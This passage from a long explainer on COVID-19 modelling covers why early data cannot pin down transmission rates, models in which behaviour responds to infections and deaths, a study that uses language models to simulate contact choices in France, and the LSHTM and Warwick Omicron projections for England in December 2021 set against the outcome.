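The ratio also depends on which lineage the variant is compared with. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 variant fitness and the impact of interventions in England* gives 1.71 relative to the original lineages but 1.51 relative to B.1.177, a variant that had spread through England during the autumn. A modeller who applies 1.71 to a β fitted to the autumn's mixture of viruses will overestimate the new epidemic.

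### Why early data cannot settle the value

A few weeks of data are usually not enough to correct a wrong transmission rate, β, because several values fit the data. Those values can imply very different epidemics.

Early case counts determine only the growth rate, βs − γ, and not β itself. Suppose a second modeller in the example country assumes that people are infectious for ten days instead of five. That modeller needs a β of 0.129 instead of 0.24 to match the growth under the partial lockdown, and has to start with 18,600 infectious people instead of 10,000 to match the 2,160 new infections on the first day. After 30 days, the two curves for daily infections differ by about 1%, too little to detect in real data. But Rt is 1.16 in the second model instead of 1.08, and the wave infects 25% of the population instead of 14%.

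The same problem arises with variants. In its consensus statement of 22 December 2020, SPI-M-O (2020) noted that B.1.1.7 might be growing faster partly because each infection led to the next one sooner, in which case the reproduction number had increased less than it appeared. Volz and colleagues tested whether speed could be the only difference. A virus that only goes through its generations faster would grow faster where infections are rising and also decline faster where they are falling. Across 42 areas over four weeks, the variant was growing while the other viruses were shrinking or level in 97 of the 168 combinations of area and week, and the reverse happened only once. The variant's reproduction number must therefore have been higher, but the test does not give its exact value.

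Noisy case counts also make it hard to tell which transmission rate applies. In the example country, cases rise by 12% a week under the partial lockdown and by 30% if β is 10% higher. A health ministry could mistake the slower growth for the faster if the share of infections found by testing rose by 16% (in relative terms) in one week. Two or three weeks of steady testing would be enough to distinguish them, but case counts also lag behind infections, so the ministry might not know the true growth rate for a month.

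Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, argue that this is a basic property of growing epidemics. They fitted an extended SIR model to the Spanish epidemic and reproduced its course accurately, but other parameter values consistent with the data gave different and even contradictory predictions. They conclude that nobody can calculate with certainty when infections will start to fall until it has happened. In a statement from Spain's national research council, CSIC (2020), they compare the problem to forecasting the weather more than a few days ahead, because small errors grow exponentially in both.

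The comparison applies better to a single prediction of the peak than to a set of scenarios. With the infectious period fixed at five days, a 10% error in the transmission rate, in either direction, does not change the order of the example country's three scenarios, and the strict lockdown still ends the epidemic. The error does change the partial lockdown's margin of safety, which a government can measure only by imposing the rules and watching the growth rate.

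Even a transmission rate, β, that fits the early data perfectly may not fit later data. Jha also tried a constant β of 0.167, which matched India's case counts well in the first weeks but soon gave far more cases than the country reported, because transmission had fallen.

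## Behaviour that changes as infections rise and fall

Most scenarios, like Jha's trial run with a constant β, fix the transmission rate while a rule lasts. But people stay at home when hospitals fill up and go out again when the news improves, and governments tighten and relax their rules for similar reasons. Report 9 included triggers for switching restrictions on and off, which represented the government's response but not the public's. A model can include both by making β depend on recent infections or deaths.

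### A transmission rate that responds to infections

Suppose that β in the example country has its usual value only while infections are rare, and falls as the number of infectious people rises:

$$\beta(I) = \frac{\beta_0}{1 + I/I_c}$$

Here β₀ is 0.15, 0.24 or 0.36, depending on the rules, and I_c is the number of infectious people at which caution has halved transmission. Let I_c be 100,000, or 1% of the population. Infections stop growing when Rt reaches 1, which now happens at

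$$I = I_c\left(\frac{\beta_0 s}{\gamma} - 1\right)$$

With no additional restrictions, the plateau is 100,000 × 0.62, or 62,000 infectious people, with about 12,400 new infections a day. The number infectious stays near this level instead of peaking at 774,000 because people become more careful if infections rise and less careful if they fall. As fewer people remain susceptible, the plateau falls slowly, halving about every six months. If immunity lasts, the epidemic eventually infects about 35% of the population instead of 58.9%. This is close to the minimum of 34.4% because there is little overshoot.

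| Rules | Infections over 30 days, fixed β | Infections over 30 days, β falls as infections rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strict lockdown | 17,800 | 15,600 |
| Partial lockdown | 83,000 | 57,000 |
| No additional restrictions | 880,000 | 210,000 |

The response has the most effect where infections would otherwise grow fastest, so it narrows the gap between the scenarios. Going from the partial lockdown to no additional restrictions now multiplies infections by less than 4 instead of nearly 11. The projection is also less sensitive to β. A 10% higher β₀ raises the plateau by 26%, whereas with a fixed β, a 10% increase doubled the month's infections. However, the plateau is proportional to I_c, the number of infections that leads people to halve their risk, and nobody knows that number in advance.

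These figures assume that people react at once. In practice they react to reported cases or deaths, which reflect infections from days or weeks earlier. If the delay is less than about five days, infections in the example country settle smoothly at the plateau. With a longer delay they overshoot it, fall below it and rise again. At around 20 days the swings no longer die out, except through the slow depletion of susceptible people, and the peaks come about 12 weeks apart. A country can therefore have repeated waves without any change in its written rules.

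### Reacting to deaths

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, worked out the mathematics for a population that watches the death rate. They started from an SEIR model and divided the rate of new infections by a term that grows with daily deaths, δ:

$$\text{new infections per day} = \frac{\beta S I}{1 + (\delta/\delta_c)^k}$$

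S and I are shares of the population here. Transmission halves when deaths reach δc, and k sets how abruptly people respond around that level. While most people are still susceptible, deaths level off at about

$$\delta \approx \delta_c\,(R_0 - 1)^{1/k}$$

Their simulated country also has 10 million people, with an R0 of 3 and an infection that kills 1% of those who catch it. If 50 deaths a day halve transmission, the formula gives a plateau of 100 deaths a day for k = 1, 71 for k = 2 and 59 for k = 4. A plateau of 71 deaths a day means about 7,100 infections a day. At that rate, infecting two-thirds of the population would take more than two and a half years, so the danger may not fade after a peak.

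The value of k also determines how much a more transmissible variant raises the plateau. Increasing R0 from 3 to 4.5 raises it by 75% if k is 1 but by only 15% if k is 4. When people and governments respond sharply at a particular death rate, deaths stay near that rate almost regardless of how transmissible the virus is.

Weitz and colleagues then added a hospital stay of 7 to 28 days before death to their model, and the plateau turned into oscillations that were larger for longer stays. They also tried a version in which people remember the cumulative death toll. Because that total never falls, people stay careful after the peak and deaths drop quickly.

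If people were simply reacting to deaths, they should have moved around least when deaths peaked. To test this, researchers compared deaths in 17 US states up to June 2020 with Google's data on movement. In most of the states, movement had started to recover before the peak. Washington was the clearest exception, and New York came close to the predicted pattern.

The simple model failed this test, so the team added fatigue, which returns movement to normal as deaths accumulate, and a lasting fall in the risk per contact, for example from masks. With both additions, the model produced a single peak with movement already rising, as in most states. With fatigue alone, infections climbed until herd immunity stopped them. The two mechanisms could therefore explain the data, but the team chose them after seeing the pattern, and other combinations might fit as well. The team acknowledges that the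 influence of awareness is hard to estimate. They argue more convincingly that anyone using a model without it will attribute the whole fall in transmission to government measures.

### A toy model of a fourth American wave

In January 2021 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz built a spreadsheet model of how the Alpha variant might spread in the United States. He called it highly speculative and invited readers to find its mistakes. The model is useful here because he added vaccination and feedback one at a time, which shows the effect of each.

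The model advances in five-day steps and counts all infections, not just positive tests. In the first version, only immunity from infection slows the virus. If the variant is 50% more infectious than the old strain, infections fall to about 40% of their early January level by mid-March while the old strain dies out, then climb to 244% of that level around 1 June. If it is 65% more infectious, the peak comes in late April and the hospital caseload reaches about five times its January level.

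For the second version, Mowshowitz assumed that the US would vaccinate 250,000 people a day until 20 January and 500,000 a day after that, choosing them at random. In the third, behaviour responds to infections as follows:

$$R_t = R_{\text{base}}\left(\frac{J_0}{\bar{J}}\right)^{0.25}$$

J₀ is the number of infections per step at the start, J̄ is the average over the previous six steps, and R_base is what the reproduction number would be if people behaved as they did at the start. The modeller chose an exponent of 0.25 by judgement. This value just avoided a further peak late in the epidemic that he thought implausible.

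| Version of the model | Share infected by the end, variant 50% more infectious | Share infected by the end, variant 65% more infectious |
|---|---|---|
| No vaccination or feedback | 63% | 75% |
| Vaccination | 36.7% | 51.5% |
| Vaccination and feedback | about 49% | 54% |
| Vaccination, with people reacting only to deaths | 56% | 63% |

Feedback increases infections here, although it reduced them in the example country, because behaviour starts from a different point. In the example country, β can only fall from its initial scale of 0.36. Mowshowitz starts with people already cautious during a severe winter wave, and they relax whenever infections drop below the level of that wave. They relax while the old strain is fading, just as the variant starts to spread quickly. Because they react to a 30-day average, they also notice the new wave late. With the more infectious variant, the peak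 moves forward by about a month, to early April.

The response is also weak. A doubling of infections lowers Rt by only 16%, and infections would have to rise fivefold to cancel out a variant that is 50% more infectious. With an exponent of 1, people respond much more strongly in both directions, and in the model they return to normal life too soon, which causes several enormous waves. Mowshowitz did not expect those waves to happen.

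The last row reflects a side effect of vaccinating old people early. Deaths fall faster than infections, so people who follow death counts feel safe sooner and take more risks. The policy still saves lives. In one comparison using the more infectious variant, there were 663,000 total deaths under this policy and 844,000 when vaccines went to people at random.

### The objections

Readers mainly objected that the feedback rule did not fit past data. The rule implies a much higher Rt for much of 2020, when infections were far lower than in December, but Rt had stayed close to 1 all year, with modest swings in both directions. One critic ran the rule on the 2020 data and found that it greatly overestimated Rt, even for the last few weeks. Defending the rule would require assuming that people had suddenly grown tired of precautions at the end of December, by just enough to offset the effect of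 rising infections.

Mowshowitz argued in his original post that people react to the level of danger, not to whether it is rising or falling. On that view, a stable Rt at a high level of infection, despite more immunity and better knowledge, was evidence of fatigue. The critic's reading seems more natural. If Rt returns to about 1 at very different levels of infection, the level alone is unlikely to determine it. People may respond to the direction of change, or the level they tolerate may drift. But the steady Rt of 2020 could not show whether people would offset a much more transmissible virus. One commenter compared this to a heated room, where a steady 70°F does not show how cold it would have to be outside before the heating failed.

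Another reader noted that Rt in London already appeared to be just below 1 under the strictest local restrictions with schools closed, and took this to refute any model in which Rt could not fall below 1 with the new variant. This slightly misstated the spreadsheet, in which Rt can fall below 1 once infections are high enough. It was a better argument against Mowshowitz's December claim that no Western country could plausibly sustain restrictions tight enough to stop the variant.

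The same reader proposed a different kind of feedback, in which governments do little until hospitals are about to be overwhelmed and then impose a lockdown. In the formula used by Weitz and colleagues, this corresponds to a large k. It would make a huge overshoot of the herd immunity threshold much less likely, because the response is strongest when infections are close to getting out of control. The reader also doubted that the variant's advantage would be the same percentage under strict rules as under loose ones.

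Mowshowitz asked for a physical mechanism that would make the percentage smaller. He also questioned whether lockdowns would last. He replied that England might stabilise infections with schools closed, but only at a very high level, and only if people kept cooperating. He doubted that the United States could reach that level of restriction.

England's January lockdown answered the first part of this quickly, since it held and brought Rt below 1 despite the variant.

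### Spring 2021 in the United States

The large American wave that Mowshowitz had warned of between March and May 2021 did not happen, as he acknowledged that July. In April the country was reporting 50,000 to 60,000 new cases a day, a quarter to a fifth of the winter peak. The spreadsheet with feedback had projected a peak slightly above January's if the variant was 50% more infectious, and a much higher one if it was 65% more infectious. The version with vaccination and no feedback came closer for the 50% variant, because its projected worst day had already passed.

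Doughton (2021), in *Can a fourth wave of COVID-19 be prevented?*, reported that modellers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle first found that fast vaccination would probably prevent a major fourth wave, but concluded that one was likely after they extended their model. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm assumed that a spring surge in Michigan and Minnesota would spread to the whole country. It barely reached neighbouring Iowa and Ohio, according to a column reposted in Hot Air's *More COVID mysteries* (2021).

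The failed projection does not show which part of the spreadsheet was wrong. The United States gave about 200 million vaccine doses in President Biden's first hundred days, roughly twice the pace Mowshowitz had assumed, and faster vaccination would have shrunk the wave under any feedback rule. The variant's advantage may also have been smaller than 50% in the United States. But the feedback rule had already failed on 2020 data available when he wrote it, so a modeller could have rejected it before spring.

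*There Is No Control System For COVID* disputes that feedback governed the American epidemic. It notes that infection rates differed relatively little between US states, despite seemingly large differences in policy and behaviour. Feedback could explain this, because people in a state with loose rules may become careful on their own, but the essay argues that a small modification of the standard transmission model explains it better. Similar totals alone cannot show whether feedback was responsible, since depletion of susceptible people and uneven contact rates can also bring the totals in different places closer together.

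### Language models in place of a formula

In all of these models, someone has to choose the response function in advance. Mao, Li and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (August 2026) by asking language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, how individual people would behave. They used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 mini, small models that were well behind the best available by then.

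The team used contact diaries that 650 people in France had filled in before the pandemic. For each person and week, a language model received the person's age and a list of everyone they had met on an ordinary day, with each contact's age and the setting. It also received a plain description of the current rules, how long they had been in force, the school calendar and the latest epidemic figures. It had to choose which contacts would still take place. The team turned the answers into a contact matrix and used it to run an age-structured epidemic model for a week. They then put the projected hospital admissions into the next week's prompt.

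The team left the calendar date and the name of the disease out of the prompts, describing it only as a feverish respiratory infection. In the forecasting test, they also withheld later hospital admissions and any later change in the rules. They made four-week forecasts starting in each of 13 successive weeks between September and December 2020, a period that includes France's second national lockdown. To limit the number of queries, they used only GPT-4o mini for this part.

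On average, the method forecast better than the alternatives. Its weighted interval score, which penalises both wide prediction intervals and outcomes that fall outside them, was 1,298 (lower is better), compared with 2,443 for a version of the same epidemic model that used mobility data and 3,047 to 4,148 for three purely statistical methods. The best statistical method did just as well at one week ahead, so the advantage came from the longer forecasts.

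The comparison somewhat favours the language model. The mobility version had to keep contacts fixed for four weeks because future mobility data were not available, and the team did not test a simple feedback formula like that of Weitz and colleagues. The results therefore suggest that letting contacts change improves a forecast, but not that this requires a language model.

The largest errors came just before the lockdown. The model simulates how the public responds to government rules but does not predict changes to those rules, so forecasts from the weeks of 12 and 26 October kept the existing rules in place when the government was about to tighten them. Projected contacts were about 50% and 38% higher, respectively, than the method's later reconstruction, and projected admissions were also too high.

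Mao and colleagues therefore repeated the test and gave the method the rules that France actually introduced, while still withholding later admissions. The average error grew from 2.8% at one week to 21.7% at four weeks. The projections now turned downward when the lockdown began, but by the fourth week they were on average 12% too low, so the method tended to overestimate the effect of the rules.

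In simulations of policies that France never adopted, keeping the late October measures instead of locking down led to 45.8% more hospital admissions over four weeks, and imposing the strictest possible measures led to 14% fewer. School closure reduced contacts among adolescents much more than among older people. These results are plausible, and stricter measures led to fewer admissions, as expected.

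The test with the real rules checks only one projection from each starting date, while a counterfactual effect is the difference between two projections, and nobody observed the outcome under the other rules. Projected admissions without a lockdown were 45.8% above the projection with the real lockdown, but only about 32% above what hospitals recorded, because the projection with the lockdown was 9.7% too low. Mao and colleagues state that their test does not establish the accuracy of any individual counterfactual effect. They also chose the two starting dates because the simulated effect of the policy change was largest then, so the estimates may not be typical.

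The language models may also have been reproducing what actually happened, since all three were trained after 2020 on text that would have included accounts of French lockdowns. The team checked this by also removing the country's name and the exact case numbers, and separately by revealing the disease, the country and the date. Forecast scores hardly changed, at 1,380 with less information and 1,241 with more, so simple recall of dates and figures is less likely to explain the results. Only a test on a new epidemic could rule out a subtler effect, because even the most heavily disguised prompt describes months of closures and stay-at-home orders, and much of what a language model has learned about behaviour under such rules comes from COVID-19.

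Datta, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling*, used language models to write and check the code of epidemic simulators. One simulator included changing behaviour, but the changes came from recorded mobility data rather than from simulated people.

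## A worked case: graded rules against Omicron in England, December 2021

England confirmed its first cases of the Omicron variant on 27 November 2021. By mid-December, Omicron infections were doubling about every two days, and ministers had to decide whether to tighten the rules around Christmas. Teams at LSHTM and the University of Warwick projected what would happen under several levels of restriction. Neither team tried to predict how people would change their behaviour voluntarily.

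### From Plan B to lockdown

In these projections, "no additional restrictions" meant Plan B, which the government announced on 8 December. It asked people to work from home where they could and required masks in most indoor public places. Nightclubs and large events had to check for proof of vaccination or a negative test.

For stricter options, the modellers reused the steps by which England had left its lockdown earlier that year. Step 2, in force from 12 April to 16 May 2021, was the mildest in LSHTM's first projections. LSHTM's *Modelling the potential impact of Omicron in England* describes it as restrictions on indoor hospitality, closure of some entertainment venues and limits on gatherings. The team later tested the looser Step 3 too. Step 1, from 8 March, had reopened schools but kept non-essential shops closed, and Step 0 was the lockdown itself.

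The modellers took their estimates of movement and transmission from each step out of lockdown in spring 2021. In December, people would have been going back towards a lockdown, so Dyson and Keeling (2021) warned in *Warwick Omicron Modelling* that the same rules might produce different behaviour.

### The LSHTM projections

In *Projected epidemiological consequences of the Omicron SARS-CoV-2 variant in England*, Barnard, Davies and colleagues used a compartmental model they had already fitted to English data from March 2020 to 1 December 2021. The data included deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, infection and antibody surveys, and vaccine coverage.

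The team did not know how far Omicron would evade existing immunity or how well boosters would work, so they chose a high and a low value for each. They assumed that antibodies' ability to neutralise the virus, as measured in laboratory studies, was either 5.1 or 12.8 times weaker against Omicron than against Delta, the dominant variant until then, and that a booster strengthened it either 4.9-fold or 2.5-fold. They used a published curve to convert these figures into vaccine effectiveness. A booster was 96.9% effective against severe Omicron disease in the best case and 83.7% in the worst, so the remaining risk was about five times as high in the worst case (16.3% against 3.1%).

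They then chose the transmission rate that made Omicron grow in the model at 0.29 a day, the growth rate seen in English test results. To match it, Omicron had to be 5–10% less transmissible than Delta if immune escape was high, or 30–35% more transmissible if escape was low. Both versions fitted because early growth depends on the transmission rate multiplied by the share of people who are susceptible.

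To model Plan B, the team lowered workplace attendance to its March 2021 level, raised vaccine uptake among young adults and reduced transmission by 7.5% to account for masks. Otherwise, people in the model behaved as they had in late November. The team also assumed that Omicron was as dangerous as Delta to someone with no immunity.

Under Plan B, daily infections rise above their January 2021 peak in all four combinations of escape and booster effectiveness. The table gives totals from 1 December 2021 to 30 April 2022 for the most optimistic combination (low escape, effective boosters) and the most pessimistic. The stricter rules run from 2 January to 30 April.

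| Rules | Admissions, optimistic | Deaths, optimistic | Admissions, pessimistic | Deaths, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B only | 175,000 | 24,700 | 492,000 | 74,800 |
| Step 2 | 122,000 | 17,100 | 332,000 | 51,000 |
| Step 1 | 83,600 | 11,300 | 210,000 | 33,000 |
| Step 0 | 70,100 | 9,500 | 172,000 | 27,000 |

In the pessimistic scenario, Steps 2, 1 and 0 avoid 160,000, 282,000 and 320,000 admissions. Tightening to Step 1 achieves most of the benefit, and going on to a full lockdown (Step 0) adds little. The properties of the virus and the vaccines mattered as much as the rules, since a four-month lockdown in the pessimistic scenario leaves about as many admissions as Plan B does in the optimistic one.

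Daily admissions had peaked at about 3,800 in January 2021. Under Plan B, the model's median peak was 2,410 in the optimistic scenario and 7,190 in the pessimistic one.

### Admissions avoided and admissions postponed

The totals in the table stop on the day the extra rules end. Barnard and colleagues continued the model to July and found that stricter rules led to a larger "exit wave" afterwards, because they leave more people uninfected, as in the rebounds described earlier. The team also assumed that booster protection lasts six months, so many of those people would be losing it by early summer. Some of the 320,000 avoided admissions were therefore only postponed. The team left the later months out of the totals because new vaccines might have arrived by then, which is also the best argument for postponing infections.

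The Warwick team's projections show how much the cut-off date can matter. This table gives the projected reduction in total admissions, compared with Plan B, if Step 2 rules had started on 28 December.

| Step 2 rules end on | Reduction counted to 28 March | Reduction counted to 31 May |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 16% | 12% |
| 28 January | 28% | 14% |
| 28 March | 37% | 35% |

The benefit of a one-month intervention is half as large when the count covers two more months. In a statement of 19 December, SPI-M-O (2021) concluded that a short, sharp intervention would lower total admissions by only a little over 10%, and that its main benefit was to spread them out. Spreading out admissions could still matter a great deal to a hospital with a fixed number of beds. The intervention would also let more people get a booster before they were exposed to the virus.

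### The Warwick projections

The Warwick model divides people into 21 age groups in each of seven regions and has a single parameter for "precautionary behaviour", which covers everything from lockdowns to voluntary mask-wearing. Dyson and Keeling assumed that a past Delta infection gave 90% protection against Omicron until immunity waned, whereas LSHTM had assumed 44% or 24%. With so much immunity in the population, Omicron had to be much more transmissible than Delta to grow as fast as it did, and the Warwick team estimated it was 3.2 times as transmissible.

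They also modelled severity at 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of Delta's. In the model, changing severity scales admissions and deaths but doesn't affect infections. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak* (Keeling and Dyson, 2024) reports that, at 50% severity, the projected peak under Plan B was 13,600 admissions a day (95% interval 9,300 to 21,300). The strongest controls tested lowered that peak to about 1,850.

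Both teams varied the start date of stricter rules. In LSHTM's first pessimistic scenario, bringing Step 1 forward by a week, from 2 January to 26 December, prevented a further 21,000 admissions and 4,200 deaths. Omicron then spread faster than the model had projected, so the team refitted it. Barnard, Davies and colleagues (2021) reported in *Omicron scenarios*, slides dated 22 December, that in most runs new rules on 28 December would come too late to make much difference. In the Warwick model, Step 2 rules from the same day still cut the peak by about half.

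So ministers had contradictory answers on whether it was worth acting after Christmas. In the LSHTM model, infection rates among the oldest people were already high by 28 December. Barnard and colleagues warned that actual rates might be lower, in which case new rules would help more than projected.

### Two kinds of severity

The scenarios in which Omicron was "as severe as Delta" caused "substantial confusion", according to LSHTM's slides. Baseline severity, which SPI-M-O calls intrinsic severity, is the risk that an infected person with no immunity will be hospitalised. Realised severity is the share of all infections in the actual population that lead to hospitalisation.

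Suppose that, with either variant, 2% of infected people with no immunity go to hospital, compared with 0.4% of those who have been vaccinated or infected before. If half of Delta's infections are in people with no immunity, 1,000 infections lead to 12 admissions. If Omicron evades immunity better, so that only a fifth of its infections are in people with none, 1,000 infections lead to about 7 admissions. Realised severity is then 40% lower, although baseline severity is the same. But if Omicron also infects three times as many people, its 3,000 infections lead to about 22 admissions, compared with 12 for Delta.

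LSHTM assumed that Omicron had the same baseline severity as Delta, which, according to SPI-M-O, roughly halved realised severity in younger age groups and lowered it less in older ones. In Warwick's "100% severity" scenario, by contrast, about twice as large a share of infections led to hospital as in the Delta wave, because the model assumed that vaccines had lost much of their effect, including among elderly people. An Omicron infection was about as likely to lead to hospital as a Delta one only in Warwick's "50% severity" scenario. A minister who heard that both teams had modelled Omicron "at Delta's severity" could not have known that the phrase meant a lower risk per infection in LSHTM's model and a doubled risk in Warwick's.

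Just before Christmas, *Some reduction in hospitalisation for Omicron v Delta in England* (van Elsland and Head) described an Imperial College analysis of 56,000 Omicron and 269,000 Delta cases. People with Omicron were 40–45% less likely to spend a night in hospital than those with Delta. For people with no immunity, the estimated reduction in the risk of any hospital visit was only 0–30%. South African data suggested a much larger reduction. In its consensus statement of 22 December, SPI-M-O (2021) gave a range of 15% to 80%, had low confidence in any single figure, and now considered Warwick's 100% scenario highly unlikely.

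Cabinet Office officials doubted that lower severity would help much, according to slides shown to ministers in mid-December (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). They estimated that there had been 300,000 Omicron infections on 16 December, which alone would lead to about 2,300 admissions a day at Delta's hospitalisation rate of 0.78%. They reasoned that if Omicron was half as severe, admissions would reach the same level about two days, or one doubling time, later. This is correct while growth continues, but halving severity also halves peak admissions.

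### The decision and the outcome

The minutes of the *Ninety-ninth SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 16 December 2021* (2021) give a projected peak of at least 3,000 hospital admissions a day in England under Plan B and state that stricter rules would be much less effective if delayed until 2022. The Cabinet Office slides offered ministers three packages, each lasting about five weeks. The mildest consisted of guidance, the second would close nightclubs and indoor hospitality, and the third would also close non-essential shops.

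The government chose none of them. England kept Plan B until late January, and the last legal restrictions ended on 24 February 2022.

According to official figures in *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*, the wave's seven-day averages peaked at 2,040 admissions a day on 1 January, 16,696 occupied beds on 12 January and 253 deaths a day on 19 January. A year earlier, hospitals had about 34,000 COVID-19 patients.

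| Projection under Plan B | Peak daily admissions in England |
|---|---|
| LSHTM, optimistic, first version | 2,410 (1,760–3,570) |
| LSHTM, pessimistic, first version | 7,190 (5,230–10,040) |
| SPI-M-O's range in the Cabinet Office slides | 3,000–10,000 |
| Warwick, 20% severity | 3,000–9,000 |
| Warwick, 50% severity | 13,600 (9,300–21,300) |
| Recorded | 2,040 |

Only LSHTM's optimistic scenario came close to what happened. Deaths were even further below the range ministers had seen, 600 to 6,000 a day at the peak.

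Infections were closer to the projections. About 5 million people in the UK had the virus at the peak, according to the Inquiry's summary, reposted in *Covid Inquiry* (Owl, 2025). If an infection stays detectable for about ten days, that means roughly 500,000 new infections a day, a little below the SPI-M-O range of 600,000 to 2 million.

Totals are harder to compare than peaks. The projections did not include BA.2, a later form of Omicron that caused a second wave in the spring, with admissions reaching 2,116 a day. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* reports more than 30,000 deaths with COVID-19 in the whole UK from November 2021 to June 2022. England has about 84% of the UK's population, and LSHTM's projection covered only five of those eight months, so deaths in England in those five months were probably below even the optimistic figure of 24,700.

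### Where the gap came from

The modellers had measured Omicron's early growth correctly. Keeling and Dyson went back to the test results and found that in early December Omicron's growth rate was about 0.4 a day higher than Delta's. Delta cases were level, so this was roughly Omicron's own growth rate. From 13 December the difference was only about 0.2, and it fell on almost the same day in all seven regions. Such a sudden and uniform slowdown suggests a national change in behaviour, since immunity would have built up at different times in different regions.

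They used a simple SIR model, with half the population susceptible and an infectious period of seven days, to calculate how such a slowdown changes the peak. On the worst day, 4.4% of the population catches the virus at a growth rate of 0.4, compared with 1.9% at 0.2. They also estimated that Omicron infections were 49% as likely as Delta infections to lead to hospitalisation (95% interval 34% to 64%).

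Each of these factors therefore cuts the peak by half or slightly more, and together they cut it by almost four-fifths. With Omicron modelled as a faster-spreading Delta, the Warwick model used mid-December data to project a peak of over 20,000 admissions a day. Multiplying that by 0.43 for behaviour and 0.49 for severity gives about 4,200, which is still twice the recorded peak.

Keeling and Dyson name two other factors. One is that people with Omicron probably became infectious sooner and stayed infectious for a shorter time, although other studies disagree about this. In the simple model, an infectious period one-third shorter lowers the peak by only about 10% if the growth rate stays the same. But a shorter infectious period also means the reproduction number was lower than the modellers thought, so the same amount of caution would have slowed the epidemic more.

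The other factor is the booster campaign, which grew from about 286,000 doses a day in November to a peak of over 850,000 in December. The number of doses can't explain why Warwick's projections of 22 December were too high, because the team had already assumed about 850,000 a day. Boosters may have protected against severe disease better than the team assumed, but in the Warwick model that counts as lower severity.

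Keeling and Dyson consider behaviour arguably the most important of the four. It is unclear how much of the change in behaviour was voluntary. It came five days after the government announced Plan B, so Plan B may have worked better than the modellers assumed. According to the Cabinet Office slides, people made 26% fewer journeys on the London Underground on 16 December than a week earlier, mostly because rush-hour trips fell, which fits the advice to work from home. But focus groups and polls also suggested that people were seeing fewer others so that they could still meet their families at Christmas. Many were also testing themselves more often, and the number of cases found with home tests rose from about 1,300 on 1 December to nearly 20,000 on 29 December.

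LSHTM's optimistic scenario came close to the outcome partly by luck. It assumed no extra caution and overestimated baseline severity, but its growth rate of 0.29 was lower than the actual rate in early December. When the team refitted the model to the faster growth, the optimistic peak rose to between 4,000 and 7,000 a day. This was further from the outcome because growth was already slowing, although the new data were accurate.

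Modellers on SPI-M-O discussed an apparent slowdown on 22 December, but had low confidence that growth had really slowed. They listed eight possible explanations, including caution, Plan B, a shortage of tests and people avoiding tests so as not to spend Christmas in isolation. A day later, the *One hundred and first SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 23 December 2021* (2021) still put doubling times at two to three days in most of the country. The usual data feeds had also stopped for the holidays, from 18 December to 5 January.

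Keeling and Dyson later refitted their model to progressively more data. Most of its projections captured the true peak only once the data extended to 11 January, ten days after admissions had peaked. Simulated epidemics gave a similar result. The growth rate could be estimated early, but the infectious period, the share of people susceptible and the hospitalisation rate could be estimated only near the peak.

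### Were the scenarios too gloomy?

In early 2022 UnHerd compared Warwick's Plan B projection with actual admissions in England, which were far lower. It also showed a Danish projection from 17 December whose range had roughly contained Denmark's admissions, and suggested that Danish modellers would have served England better. A closer projection was possible in Denmark, but its population and rules differed from England's.

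Modellers usually reply that scenarios are not forecasts. *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, a study of Warwick's earlier projections, makes this argument but accepts that projections must stay broadly consistent with the real epidemic to help with planning.

The reply is weaker here than for Imperial's Report 9, because the government kept Plan B and added nothing, as the scenario assumed. But people changed their behaviour, which the modellers had openly left out. SPI-M-O's table of assumptions about voluntary behaviour lists "None" for both teams. Dyson and Keeling wrote on 22 December that their Plan B scenario was probably an overestimate, since people would become more careful as infections rose. The Warwick team modelled half the effect of Step 2, starting on 28 December, as a rough stand-in for voluntary caution. This lowered the peak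 by only 10–20%, but the real change was larger and had begun two weeks earlier.

The summary that ministers saw was less cautious. The Cabinet Office slides of 17 December presented 3,000 to 10,000 admissions a day as SPI-M-O's consensus on what keeping Plan B "would mean", which reads like a forecast. Two days later, SPI-M-O said that nobody could assign probabilities to the different outcomes. The slides list uncertainties beneath the range but don't mention behaviour until three slides later. SAGE's minimum of 3,000 was higher than LSHTM's optimistic median of 2,410, although by then there was good reason to think that the epidemic in LSHTM's first version grew too slowly.

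The critics therefore have a good case against how the results were presented, but a weaker one against the modelling. Keeling and Dyson accept part of the criticism. They write that the teams tested lower severity, shorter infections and changed behaviour, but mostly in side analyses that the main results did not fully reflect. They still defend the projections as precautionary. The advice was also accurate in the short term. On 16 December SAGE expected 1,000 to 2,000 admissions a day by the end of the year, and the average on 1 January was 2,040.

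The UK Covid-19 Inquiry drew a different lesson from the same winter. In its summary, it concluded that all four UK governments took an approach in the second half of 2021 that carried "an element of risk", and that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants or the vaccines less effective. Omicron was milder and the vaccines did work, but when ministers decided against new restrictions, estimates of the reduction in severity still ranged from 15% to 80%. A 15% reduction would have meant about four times as many admissions as an 80% reduction.

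## Comparing a projection with other published forecasts

Many COVID-19 projections appear to disagree because their figures describe different things, as in the disagreement over Omicron's severity. A reader has to check that two figures are comparable before deciding which is more believable.

### What to match

| Match | Typical mismatch |
|---|---|
| Place | One figure covers the whole UK and the other only England |
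| Population | One covers everyone and the other only adults |
| Dates | One total stops in March and the other in May |
| Quantity counted | One counts infections and the other people with symptoms, or reported cases |
| Rules assumed | One keeps the existing rules and the other has no rules at all |
| Data cut-off | One team's data end before a new variant or a lockdown, and the other's after it |

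If the figures still differ, the next step is to compare the numbers used to produce them. In *Guidelines for multi-model comparisons of the impact of infectious disease interventions*, den Boon, Jit and colleagues (2019) recommend comparing intermediate results such as infections as well as final ones such as deaths. They also warn against changing inputs just to make the models agree, because that hides real uncertainty from the people making decisions.

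Intervals need the same care as central values. A 90% interval is narrower than a 95% one from the same model, and an interval may be very narrow only because the modeller fixed most of the inputs. Two forecasts can have central values that are far apart even when each value lies inside the other forecast's interval.

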